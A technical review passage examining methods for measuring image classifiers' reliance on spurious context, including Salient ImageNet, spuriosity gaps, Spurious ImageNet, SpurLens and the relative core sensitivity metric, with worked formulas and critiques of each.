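Other evidence supports this. Neuhaus and colleagues used a different robust network to find spurious features, and several ordinary networks made the same mistakes on photographs that contained only a spurious feature. They conclude that spurious features come mainly from the training images, not the particular network. Wang and colleagues tested 89 models and found that they tended to depend on spurious features in the same classes.

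These results support using the labelled features to test other models, but they don't rule out that other models use cues the robust network doesn't. The robust network misclassifies 42% of ImageNet's ordinary test images, so more accurate models have presumably learned patterns that it has not, and some of those may be spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues also accept that not every model picks up every spurious correlation. Singla and Feizi claim to find only a subset of the features that models use, and they call core accuracy incomplete because there may be spurious features they did not find. A model can therefore do well on Salient ImageNet by relying on unlabelled context.

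### Whether five neural features are enough

Singla and Feizi counted the spurious features at each rank in the first release. Every rank had at least 19, and ranks 4 and 5 had more than the first three, so there are probably many more at ranks 6 and below. Singla and Feizi say a more thorough analysis may need to look at more than five features per class.

Neuhaus and colleagues object instead that the top five features are often too similar to one another. For hummingbirds, all five respond to much the same kind of photograph, and none picks out the bird feeder. Salient ImageNet also has no spurious feature for koala or freight car, although they found that the network that supplied its labels is affected by plants when classifying koalas and by graffiti when classifying freight cars. The freight car omission is striking because Singla and Feizi's instructions to workers use graffiti on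 a freight car as an example of something that is not part of the object.

The size of the test set supports this objection. If the five neural features of a class were unrelated, their five lists of 65 images would overlap only by chance and cover about 294 different images in a class of 1,300. They cover 227 on average, so the same photographs tend to activate several of the top five. Some of this overlap may come from clear, typical photographs that activate all five features, but it still makes the lists less varied than they could be.

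Neuhaus and colleagues replace importance with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. For each image of a class, they multiply every activation by its weight for the class. They then look for combinations of neural features whose contributions vary most from image to image, whereas Singla and Feizi look for single neural features with a high average contribution. A bird feeder that appears in only some images creates this kind of variation, as the fish did in the invented example. The components are also at right angles to each other, so they tend to pick out different groups of images. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied the method to the same robust ResNet-50, one of the top five components corresponded to the feeder.

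Salient ImageNet has 630 spurious features in 357 classes, and Neuhaus and colleagues report 322 in 233 classes, but the counts are not directly comparable. Neuhaus and colleagues examined ten components per class with another network, and counted a feature only if it met stricter conditions intended to show that it was harmful. When they used Singla and Feizi's network, five components per class and similarly loose conditions, they found more spurious features than Salient ImageNet has. The hummingbird, koala and freight car cases show that a class without a labelled spurious feature may still have an important one.

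### Whether the maps cover the whole pattern

A neural activation map is a blurry enlargement of 49 values. It marks where a neural feature is most active, which may not be everywhere the pattern appears. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their masks overlap with the pattern but may not cover it completely. They therefore add mild noise to the marked region instead of blacking it out, so the content of the image stays visible even if the mask is inaccurate.

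More seriously, Singla and colleagues found that core masks often missed part of the object and that spurious masks sometimes covered much of it. In one example, a spurious mask centred on the background also covered a large part of the core region. Adding noise to the area under that mask would also corrupt the object, so any loss of accuracy would look like reliance on context.

They made two changes. They first combined the core maps of each image by taking the highest value at every pixel, and then enlarged the result by dilation, which replaces each value with the highest value nearby:

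$$[\mathrm{dil}(m)]_{p,q} = \max_{u,v \in [-k,k]} m_{p+u,\,q+v}.$$

With $k = 2$, each round extends the bright areas of the mask by 2 pixels in every direction. They ran 15 rounds, for a total of 30 pixels, about the width of one position in the original 7 by 7 map. The second change was to stop using the maps of spurious features in their measurements. When they want to leave the object intact, they instead disturb everything outside the enlarged core mask.

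These changes largely solve the overlap between the masks, but an enlarged mask around a small object takes in some of its surroundings, because thirty pixels is more than an eighth of the image's width. The fingers next to a band aid could easily fall inside the mask and count as core. The region outside the mask includes all the context in the image, whether or not workers labelled it. The measurement therefore depends less on the 630 spurious labels, but it is also less specific, because it no longer separates the water from the riverbank.

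### Whether every cue has a place in the image

Heatmaps work for cues that occupy a region of the image, like fingers or water. Singla and Feizi note that their method might not be effective for signals such as gender or race, which have no single location for a heatmap to mark.

Wang and colleagues show that the same neural features can sometimes reveal such a cue. They trained a new linear layer on top of the fixed robust network to tell blond from brown hair in CelebA. The heatmaps showed only that some of the important neural features were active on the face instead of the hair. The images with the highest activations appeared to show people of one race, and those with the lowest activations people of another. Wang and colleagues infer that a model may associate brown skin with brown hair, and so make more mistakes on people with brown skin and blond hair.

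The comparison with the lowest activations was essential, but the workers who labelled Salient ImageNet saw only the five images with the highest activations. Skin colour was also relatively easy to identify because skin is visible in a particular part of the picture. If a class's photographs tended to be blurred or have a yellowish tint, the cue would cover the whole image, including the object. Workers would then probably see a heatmap with no clear focus, or one that happened to be reddest on the object, and label the feature core.

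## Testing labelled features on natural images

Adding noise to part of an image produces a picture unlike any photograph. Wang and colleagues object that a model may behave differently on such pictures than on real photographs with a cue missing. Some models are also trained on noisy images, so a small drop in accuracy may only mean that the model is robust to noise. Two groups have therefore tested spurious features on unaltered photographs. Wang and colleagues look for photographs of the object without its usual context, and Neuhaus and colleagues look for photographs of the context without the object.

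### Ranking the images of a class by spuriosity

Spuriosity is how strongly a class's known spurious features are present in an image. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the neural features that workers labelled spurious for Salient ImageNet. Write $S(c)$ for the set of these neural features for class $c$, and $r_j(x)$ for the activation of neural feature $j$ on image $x$. Over the images of the class, this activation has mean $\mu_{jc}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{jc}$. The spuriosity of the image is then

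$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{j \in S(c)} \frac{r_j(x) - \mu_{jc}}{\sigma_{jc}} .$$

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts all the neural features on one scale, so a feature with large values does not dominate. Suppose a class has two spurious features, water and rocks. If an image's water activation is two standard deviations above the class average and its rock activation is one below, its spuriosity is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so a strong cue and a missing cue can partly cancel out.

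Wang and colleagues sort the images of each class by this number. The otters at the top of the ranking are in rippling water, and those at the bottom are on land. In the class "lighter", the top images show flames in the dark.

They measure a model's bias in a class by its spuriosity gap (their own term is "spurious gap"), which is its accuracy on the 10 highest-ranked of the class's 50 validation images minus its accuracy on the 10 lowest-ranked. They calculate the gap for the 357 classes with at least one labelled spurious feature, which gives 3,570 images in each group. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the lowest-ranked images, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The gap for a single class is much less precise, because one image changes a model's accuracy on either group of 10 by 10 points.

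Wang and colleagues found negative gaps in 15.7% of the classes. For "car wheel", the models were on average 54.2 percentage points less accurate on the images with the most spurious context. The spurious feature is the body of the car, so the top-ranked images show much of a car, and a model is likely to name the car instead of the wheel. Wang and colleagues call this spurious feature collision.

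In many of these images, the model's answer is probably true. Wang and colleagues checked a later relabelling of the validation set, which records whether an image contains objects from several classes. Across the whole validation set, 14% of images do. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, the figure is 80% for the tenth of images with the highest spuriosity and 8% for the tenth with the lowest. A model that answers "sports car" for a photograph of a sports car and its wheels is marked wrong only because ImageNet allows one label per image. Negative gaps also offset positive ones when averaged over classes, so a model's average gap can understate how much context affects its answers.

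### Whether low-ranked images are harder for other reasons

An otter on land may be half hidden by undergrowth, or the photograph may be dark or blurred. A dark photograph could easily lower the activation of the water feature and make the otter harder to recognise, even if the model did not rely on water. The gap would then partly measure photograph quality.

Wang and colleagues answer that low-ranked images differ from typical ones only in lacking cues that people have judged spurious. They add that these images can even be easier, since the low-ranked lighters are much easier to see than the ones in the dark. They also have some indirect evidence that low-ranked images aren't simply difficult ones, because retraining a model's final layer on images it had misclassified reduced the gap far less than retraining on low-ranked images did. But misclassified images include many with wrong or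 ambiguous labels, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they are a poor stand-in for images with small or hidden objects.

Object size probably shrinks the measured gap. A neural feature's activation is an average over all positions in the image, so it tends to be higher when water fills more of the picture, which leaves less room for the otter. *Corner Cases* likewise found stronger spurious cues where the core features were smaller. If objects in the top-ranked images tend to be smaller, those images should be harder to classify, and the true effect of context would be larger than the measured gap.

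Hidden objects and poor photographs may explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues do not report comparing object size or visibility at the two ends of the ranking, although object masks would make this possible. They find that different models have large gaps in the same classes, but this doesn't rule out poor images as a cause, because a half-hidden otter is difficult for every model.

A wrong label would be a more serious problem. If workers label a core feature spurious, the ranking sorts images by how clearly they show the object, and almost any model will do worse on the lowest-ranked images. Some labels were decided by a single vote. Three workers said that one neural feature for the alpine ibex responded to the background or a separate object, while two said that it responded to the animal. Neuhaus and colleagues found that four of the five neural features for "groom" respond to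 nearly the same photographs, yet the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core, deciding three of the four labels by three votes to two.

A low activation also does not prove that a cue is absent. To support this part of the method, Wang and colleagues show high-ranked and low-ranked images from five randomly chosen classes, a validation they describe as qualitative. The contrast is clearer in the training set, which has about 25 times as many images to rank, than in the 50 validation images per class that they use to calculate the gap.

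### Finding spurious features with neural PCA

Neuhaus and colleagues find their cues by applying neural PCA, the principal component analysis used to identify the bird feeder, to another robust ResNet-50. On image $x$, neural feature $j$ adds $\psi_j(x) = w_{ij}\, r_j(x)$ to the score of class $i$.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues collect the contributions of all 2,048 neural features in a vector $\psi(x)$ and calculate its average $\bar\psi$ over the $N$ training images of the class. They then form the matrix

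$$C = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\psi(x_n) - \bar\psi\big)\big(\psi(x_n) - \bar\psi\big)^{T} .$$

The eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of this matrix are directions at right angles to one another, in order of how much the contributions vary along them. Each eigenvector has length 1 and gives one component. The component's contribution to the class score of an image is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\, \big\langle \psi(x) - \bar\psi,\; v_l \big\rangle ,$$

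where the angle brackets stand for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The contributions of all the components, added to the average score of the class, give exactly the score of the image.

A made-up example has only two neural features, which respond to different parts of a bird feeder. The component has $v = (0.6,\, 0.8)$, and in one photograph the two features add 1.2 and 1.6 more to the "hummingbird" score than they do on average. The first factor is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the second is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0. The component therefore adds 1.4 × 2.0 = 2.8 to the score, which equals the sum of the two extra contributions, 1.2 + 1.6.

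People cannot inspect 2,048 components for each class, so Neuhaus and colleagues take the 128 with the most variation and generate a picture for each. They start from a plain grey image and alter it to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible, within a limit on the total change. They keep the ten components whose pictures the network assigns to the class with the most confidence. If the network classifies a picture of a feeder without a bird as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably enough to produce that answer. Singla and Feizi's feature attacks start from a photograph, so they may only strengthen a pattern already in it.

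A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's generated picture and at the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l$. Heatmaps from GradCAM, a common method for locating the image regions behind a score, accompanied all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious if it met all of the following conditions:

- the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object;
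- the five training images consistently showed the same thing;
- the heatmaps were mostly off the object.

Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and yielded 337 spurious components. A second person checked only these components and rejected 15, leaving 322, so any spurious features that the first person had missed were not recovered.

Labelling Salient ImageNet took far more work. Its 25,000 judgements, at about 45 seconds each, come to more than 300 hours.

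### Web photographs of the cue without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested spurious features on real photographs rather than generated pictures. They sorted the 9 million images of OpenImages, a public collection of web photographs, by the value of $\alpha_l$ for each spurious component they wanted to test. For hummingbird, freight car and koala, they examined the top 625 images that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept an image if it did not show the object and three ordinary networks also assigned it to the class. This left between 77 images (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car) per class.

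Many of the hummingbird images showed red flowers, partly because OpenImages has few photographs of feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore also searched the photo site Flickr for "hummingbird feeder" and filtered the results. All four networks classified feeders with no birds as hummingbirds. They also classified graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas.

These photographs show that the cue alone can trigger the class, but not how often it does, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only the images that fooled the networks. They also collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, of canals and buildings without a gondola, and of US flags without a flagpole, regardless of what any network predicted. Their robust network classified six of the feeders as "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes as "gondola" and seven of the flags as "flagpole". The effect is therefore common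 for these three cues, at least in this network, which classifies only 57.4% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly.

They then built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet to test other models. It has 100 classes, each with one spurious feature and 75 photographs. For each photograph, two people had to agree that it showed the spurious feature and not the class object, and at least two of the four networks had to classify it as that object. This last condition puts those four networks at a disadvantage in any comparison, because the images were selected partly for their mistakes.

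The score for each class measures how well a model separates these 75 photographs, which show the cue without the object, from ImageNet's ordinary test images of the class. It is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that the model gives the class a higher probability on a random test image of the class than on a random cue-only photograph. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The mean over the 100 classes was 0.630 for the robust network that supplied the components and 0.803 for ConvNeXt-L.

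A model can have a high AUC and still rely on the cue. The spurious feature of "quill" is handwriting, and a ConvNeXt-L with pretraining on ImageNet-21k has an AUC of 0.93 for this class, but it answers "quill" for more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill. The AUC stays high because the network gives even higher probabilities to most photographs with a quill. Neuhaus and colleagues describe "puck" as a worse case, in which all 75 photographs without a puck are classified as "puck". The puck is tiny or invisible in many ImageNet photographs, and they conclude that predictions of this class depend entirely on hockey players and the rink. The share of cue-only photographs that a model misclassifies is easier to interpret than the AUC, and the two are best read together.

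### How the assumptions differ

| | Salient ImageNet with noise | Spuriosity gap | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the cue | One neural feature with a high average contribution | The same neural features | A combination of neural features whose contribution varies |
| Who judges it | Five workers, by majority | The same workers | Two people, who must agree |
| Test images | Training photographs with added noise | Ordinary validation photographs | Web photographs |
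| Object in the image | Yes | Yes | No |
| Needs masks | Yes | No | No |

All three tests depend on a robust network to find the cues and on people to judge them. Salient ImageNet also assumes that a neural activation map covers the right part of the image. The spuriosity gap avoids this assumption by using only the total activation, but it assumes that this activation tracks the presence of the cue and that the photographs at the two ends of the ranking are otherwise about equally difficult to classify. Any mistakes in the workers' labels also affect its results.

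Spurious ImageNet depends less on the accuracy of the neural features than Salient ImageNet does, since the components only help to find candidates and people look at every test photograph. It also covers cues that Salient ImageNet lacks, as 46 of its 100 classes have no spurious feature in Salient ImageNet and therefore no spuriosity gap. But if nearly every photograph of a space bar shows the other keys, their contribution may vary little from image to image, and neural PCA could miss them. Singla and Feizi's measure would give such a cue high importance.

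The two tests on natural photographs also measure different mistakes, so a model can do badly on one and well on the other. Failing to recognize a cow on a beach widens the spuriosity gap, while labelling a photo of an empty feeder as a hummingbird lowers the score on Spurious ImageNet.

### Automating the labels

Wang and colleagues suggested two ways to replace human labellers. A segmentation program could outline the object, and software could then label a neural feature spurious if most of its activation fell outside the outline. Alternatively, a model such as CLIP could rank images by their similarity to a written description of a cue, such as "water". Researchers could drop cues that made no difference to accuracy.

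*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses a system close to the second suggestion to test multimodal language models, which answer written questions about images. For each class, the language model GPT-4 first proposes 32 objects or backgrounds that often appear with the object. Further questions to GPT-4 filter out proposals that are parts of the object, such as the screen of a laptop, or that are hard to locate, such as sunlight. The object detector OWLv2 then searches every image for each remaining cue, and the images are ranked by its confidence that the cue is present.

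They ask the model under test whether it sees the object in the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked images, or 100 of each on COCO, another collection of everyday photographs, and average the answers over three phrasings of the question. The result for each class is the cue with the largest gap in recognition rate between the two groups. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of images with unusual surroundings, such as a warehouse. The same procedure works on images without the object. For the model LLaVA and the object "bird", the most influential cue was a feeder.

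People checked a random sample of the detector's decisions at both ends of the rankings and agreed with 93% of them on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. For some cues, Hosseini and colleagues also replaced the detector's decisions with human ones, and the recalculated gaps were close to the originals. These checks are stronger evidence than Wang and colleagues give that cues are absent from low-ranked images. They do not test GPT-4's judgement that a cue is not part of the object, although Hosseini and colleagues found that other language models proposed many of the same cues.

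*SpurLens* also returns to guessing cues in advance, using a language model. GPT-4 can suggest a road as a cue for a fire hydrant, but it would probably not have suggested the metal token in the chest X-rays. Hosseini and colleagues aim to find strong cues reliably, not exhaustively, and they warn that their results cannot be used to compare models directly. The system picks the most influential cue for each model separately, so two models' gaps for the same class may involve different cues.

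Like Salient ImageNet, sparse autoencoders start from the model itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses another network's activations using a large set of new units, only a few of which are active at once. Each unit tends to respond to a single pattern, which could help where one neural feature responds to several. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied one to an object detector and looked at the 64 examples that most activated each unit. One unit responded to hands, and *BlueGlass* suggests that the detector may sometimes use a hand as a shortcut. The examples show what the unit responds to, but establishing that the detector relies on hands would take a further test.

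Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, ran a test of this kind on a related method, which also traces how units in different layers affect one another. For each of 50 random ImageNet classes, they replaced the activations of the ten most important units with their averages. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% for a CLIP model and from 70% to 44% for a supervised vision transformer, while replacing random units had little effect. The models clearly rely on these units, but the test can't confirm that a unit is spurious, because it would give the same result for a core feature such as fur as for a spurious one such as water.

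Comparisons with human judgements have been small. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study, initially with 21 participants, of two sparse autoencoder units from a model applied to bird photographs. One unit responded to leafless branches and the other to water, which are both part of a bird's surroundings. Participants named each pattern from five images, as the automated system does, and then rated how strongly it appeared in different parts of ten more. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for just two units. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe neural features in words, compares its descriptions with Salient ImageNet's top five features for six classes, three with mainly core features and three with strongly spurious ones.

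Both comparisons concern what pattern a unit responds to. An automated system must also decide whether that pattern is part of the object, and Salient ImageNet's 5,000 labels could be used to test that decision on a much larger scale. Even a perfect system would not match every label, because the workers often split three to two on classes like "groom".

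## Measuring reliance by adding noise to core and context regions

With masks, researchers can add noise to one part of a photograph, leave the rest unchanged and see whether a model still names the object. Singla and colleagues start from the premise that noise in a region should not affect a model's answers if the model does not use that region. If the noise lowers accuracy, then, the model was using the region. If accuracy holds up, the model may be ignoring the region, or it may still be able to make out the region's content through the noise.

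### The noise and the result for "drake"

Singla and Feizi take an image $x$ and a soft mask $m$, and draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Calling these random numbers $z$, the noisy image is

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot m),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The number $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and they use $\sigma = 0.25$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Where the mask is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. Where the mask is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.05, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. The noise therefore fades out towards the edge of the marked region.

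Singla and Feizi add noise to the region instead of filling it with black because ImageNet models have not trained on photographs with black areas, so a fall in accuracy might come from the strangeness of the picture rather than the missing content. Noise also occurs in real photographs, from camera sensors and electronic circuits. They chose a noise strength of 0.25 because the content of the images stays visible, so they would expect a model's predictions to stay the same.

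Noise changed the predictions a great deal for some classes, such as drakes (male ducks). An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 95.4% of ImageNet's drakes correctly. Singla and Feizi tested the class's five neural features one at a time, each on the 65 images that activate it most. Noise on either of the two spurious features, one of which is water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points. Noise on any of the three core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a labelled spurious feature, noise on a spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature.

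Singla and Feizi conclude that the network relies mostly on spurious features to recognise drakes. The large drops are good evidence that it uses the water, but the small drops are weaker evidence that it makes little use of the bird, because noise on the head leaves the body and wings clear.

The noise was also larger in the spurious regions, because their maps covered more of the image. Its $\ell_2$ length was 47 and 55 for the two spurious features and 29 to 37 for the three core ones. Singla and Feizi then repeated the test with a higher $\sigma$ on the core features to make the lengths similar. The table shows some of the results as percentage points of accuracy lost. For drake, it gives the core feature with the largest loss and the spurious feature with the smallest.

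| Class | Core feature, σ = 0.25 | Core feature, noise of similar length | Spurious feature, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 41.5 |
| Wok | 1.5 | 3.1 | 46.2 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar (a bird) | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |

They published this comparison for 15 of the 34 classes and report similar trends, which hold for 11 of the 15. In the other four, noise in the core region now reduced accuracy more than noise in the spurious region, although for one of these, bulbul, the difference was a single image. Equal $\sigma$ makes large regions look important, but equal length also introduces a bias, toward small regions. To put the same amount of noise into a smaller region, they had to raise $\sigma$ to as much as 0.6, which may hide details that remain visible at 0.25.

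### The first core and spurious accuracies

To compare whole models, Singla and Feizi combined each image's spurious maps into one mask and its core maps into another. Core accuracy is a model's accuracy with noise in the spurious mask, and spurious accuracy is its accuracy with noise in the core mask, so each is named after the region without noise. A model that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy.

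Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50, a wider ResNet and two EfficientNets. At every noise level, each network lost about as much accuracy from noise in the spurious regions as from noise in the core regions. They concluded that none of the four distinguished much between the object and its context.

Singla and colleagues later found that the two accuracies were not comparable. Core accuracy was measured on images with a spurious map and spurious accuracy on images with a core map. These sets differ because each neural feature has maps only for its own top 65 images. In Salient ImageNet-1M, the images with spurious maps would come from 357 classes and those with core maps from 985. A model could easily be more accurate on one set than the other even without noise. Some spurious maps also overlapped the object, so noise meant for the context corrupted the object too.

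### The revised accuracies

The revised version measures both accuracies on the same images, those with at least one core map. Singla and colleagues use the core mask enlarged by dilation, written $\tilde c$. Its complement, $1 - \tilde c$, is high wherever $\tilde c$ is low, and replaces the spurious maps. The two noisy images are

$$x + \sigma\,\big(z \odot (1-\tilde c)\big) \quad \text{for core accuracy}, \qquad x + \sigma\,(z \odot \tilde c) \quad \text{for spurious accuracy},$$

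again with $\sigma = 0.25$. They calculate the share of correct answers in each class and average over the classes, so a class with many images counts no more than one with few.

The earlier conclusion no longer holds after the revision. ResNet-50 classifies 92.22% of the clean images correctly, 84.47% with noise in the context and 57.59% with noise in the core region. Noise in the core region therefore lowers its accuracy by more than four times as much as noise in the context. All 42 models that Singla and colleagues tested had higher core accuracy than spurious accuracy. The images, classes and masks all changed at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the earlier result came from overlapping masks and how much from unequal sets of images.

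The revision excludes the 15 classes without a core feature, such as space bar, seat belt and miniskirt, because their images have no core map. In the remaining classes, it also excludes images that were in the test set only for their water or branches and have no core map. Context probably matters more than usual in both cases, so leaving them out makes models look less reliant on it.

The complement doesn't separate the regions perfectly either, because the masks are soft. A pixel with $\tilde c = 0.5$ receives half-strength noise in both tests.

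### Deriving relative core sensitivity

The gap between core and spurious accuracy is not enough to rank models, because a model that tolerates noise well will have high accuracy in both tests, and so a small gap, however much it relies on context. Singla and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average accuracy under noise.

Let core accuracy be $a_C$, spurious accuracy be $a_S$ and their average be $\bar a$. The two accuracies add up to $2\bar a$, so if the average is fixed, the gap $a_C - a_S$ grows only when $a_C$ rises and $a_S$ falls by the same amount. The gap is largest when $a_C$ reaches 100% or $a_S$ reaches 0%.

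- If $\bar a$ is below one half, $a_S$ reaches 0 first. Core accuracy is then $2\bar a$, so the largest gap is $2\bar a$.
- If $\bar a$ is above one half, $a_C$ reaches 1 first. Spurious accuracy is then $2\bar a - 1$, so the largest gap is $1 - (2\bar a - 1) = 2(1-\bar a)$.

At exactly one half, both limits give a gap of 1. In every case the largest gap is the smaller of the two expressions, which gives the formula for relative core sensitivity (RCS):

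$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)} .$$

For ResNet-50, the average of 0.8447 and 0.5759 is 0.7103, so the largest possible gap is 2 × (1 − 0.7103) = 0.5794. The actual gap is 0.2688, which gives an RCS of 0.2688 / 0.5794 = 0.464. An RCS of 1 would mean the largest possible gap, 0 would mean the model was equally accurate with noise in either region, and a negative score would mean that noise in the context lowered accuracy more.

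The formula becomes easier to interpret when written in terms of errors. Let $e_C = 1 - a_C$ be the error rate with noise in the context and $e_S = 1 - a_S$ the error rate with noise in the core region. Then

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{e_S - e_C}{e_S + e_C} \;\text{ if } \bar a \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{a_C + a_S} \;\text{ if } \bar a \le \tfrac12 .$$

When the average of the two accuracies is above one half, the score depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. ResNet-50 makes 2.73 times as many errors with noise in the core region as with noise in the context, which gives it a score of 0.464. Any other model in this range with the same ratio would get the same score. When the average is below one half, the score depends instead on the ratio of the two accuracies.

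Other researchers have since used RCS to evaluate models that they retrained to rely less on context. Examples include *AttributionScanner* (2024) and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), which multiplies the score by 100.

### Relative foreground sensitivity and RIVAL10

The formula is older than RCS. Moayeri and colleagues had introduced it as relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), with $a_{bg}$ for accuracy when the background is noisy and $a_{fg}$ for accuracy when the object is noisy:

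$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)} .$$

RFS comes from a plot in which each model is a point in a square, with $a_{fg}$ on the horizontal axis and $a_{bg}$ on the vertical one. Models on the diagonal do equally well in both tests. RFS is a model's distance from the diagonal divided by the greatest distance possible for a point in the square with the same average of $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$.

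Moayeri and colleagues built a dataset called RIVAL10, whose masks come from people instead of a neural network. It has 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, each made from two ImageNet classes. The "truck" class, for instance, combines moving vans and semi-trailer trucks, and "equine" combines sorrel horses and zebras. Each photograph has a mask of the whole object, labels for 18 attributes, such as wheels, beak or floppy ears, and a mask for each attribute present.

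Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk drew the masks. To qualify, they had to draw five attribute masks with an average overlap of at least 0.7 with the correct ones. Overlap is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. On hidden checks during the work, the average overlap was 0.745. So human masks are not exact either, but they don't depend on what a robust network has learned or on a vote about whether a feature is core.

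Moayeri and colleagues used about 5,000 test images and seven noise levels, from $\sigma = 0.12$ to $\sigma = 0.82$, and clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1. They repeated each test ten times with fresh noise, for about 350,000 trials per model. They also calculated RFS for single images by replacing accuracy with the probability the model gives to the correct class. This score was often negative for photographs of ships.

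Before testing each model, they froze it and trained a new linear layer on the ten RIVAL10 classes. This let them compare very different models on the same task, and all of the models reached more than 90% accuracy. But Singla and colleagues object that the new layer changes the weights on the neural features, and therefore how much the model relies on each one. The coarser task may also make some core features unnecessary. For example, a network that only has to recognise "dog" can ignore the features that distinguish a Labrador from a golden retriever.

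| | RFS | RCS |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | Drawn by people | Enlarged maps of core neural features |
| ImageNet classes covered | 20, merged into 10 | 985 |
| Test images | About 5,000 | Those with a core map, out of 226,946 |
| Models in the main comparison | 17 | 42 |
| Noise levels | 7 | 1 |
| New linear layer for every model | Yes | No |

### A weak model with a high score

ViT-T/16, a very small vision transformer, is the least accurate of the 42 models in Singla and colleagues' comparison, classifying 61.06% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 36.81% with noise in the context and to 11.73% with noise in the core region. These two accuracies average 24.3%, which is below 50%, so RCS is their difference (25.08 points) divided by their sum (48.54 points), or 0.517. Only three models score higher, all of them convolutional networks. No other transformer scores above 0.35.

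Adding noise to the context lowers ViT-T/16's accuracy by 24 points, more than for any other model in the comparison. The model still scores well on RCS because noise on the object lowers its accuracy even more, leaving it with few correct answers. RCS compares the two regions and does not measure how much a model depends on context in absolute terms, so a model can depend heavily on context and still rank near the top.

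The score also depends on which half of the formula applies. If the formula used the ratio of errors for averages below one half too, ViT-T/16 would score 0.17, close to the lowest of the 42 models. Only two other models, both ResNet versions of CLIP, have an average below one half, but the scores of these three are hard to compare with the rest.

### A model that improves when its context is noisy

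EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, classifies 87.18% of the clean images correctly and 91.16% of the images with noise in the context. Three other convolutional networks are also more accurate with this noise, by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. The test's premise covers only falls in accuracy, so it doesn't directly explain what a rise means.

One possible explanation is that the context was misleading. Many photographs show several objects, and noise in the context may keep the model from naming one of the other objects, such as the car around a car wheel. But all 42 models were tested on the same photographs, and 38 got worse. EfficientNet-B4's clean accuracy is also suspiciously low, since the smaller EfficientNet-B0 reaches 89.52%. The weights or the way the images were prepared may have lowered B4's accuracy. RCS doesn't reflect any of this because its formula doesn't include clean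 accuracy, and EfficientNet-B4 receives an unremarkable 0.333.

Singla and colleagues use EfficientNet-B4 to show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to core accuracy. Inception-V4, another convolutional network, has almost the same clean accuracy (87.55%) but a core accuracy of only 81.93%, more than 9 points lower. Much of that difference probably comes from EfficientNet-B4's greater tolerance of noise rather than less use of context, since it is also nearly 15 points more accurate when the noise is on the object. The two models' RCS values, 0.333 and 0.283, are much closer than one would expect from their core accuracies.

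### Errors that the noise did not cause

Leaving out clean accuracy also affects ordinary rows of the table, though less visibly. The error rates in RCS include images that the model already got wrong without noise. These errors count in both tests, so they cancel in the difference between the two error rates but still add to the sum it is divided by, which pulls the score towards zero.

This can change the order of two ResNet-50 networks. One was trained normally, and the other is a robust model trained adversarially with changes of length up to 3.

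| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Points lost from noise in the context | 7.75 | 5.08 |
| Points lost from noise in the core region | 34.64 | 25.72 |
| RCS | 0.464 | 0.309 |
| Same formula, counting only the points lost | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The robust network relies more on context than the ordinary network, as measured by RCS. But noise on the object reduces the robust network's accuracy 5.1 times as much as noise in the context, compared with 4.5 times for the ordinary network. Judged only by lost accuracy points, the robust network would therefore seem to rely slightly less on context.

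However, counting only lost points isn't a good replacement for RCS. EfficientNet-B4 gains accuracy when noise is added to the context, so it would score about 10 on a scale that should end at 1. The score would also be unstable for models that lose very little in either test. Still, the comparison shows that a low RCS can partly reflect mistakes unrelated to the noise.

### Noise that leaves a region readable

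DeiT-B/16, the largest DeiT transformer in the comparison, loses 4.1 points from noise in the core region and 1.1 points from noise in the context. The noise is weak enough that the network can still recognise what is in the noisy region, so these losses don't show that it barely uses the object or the context.

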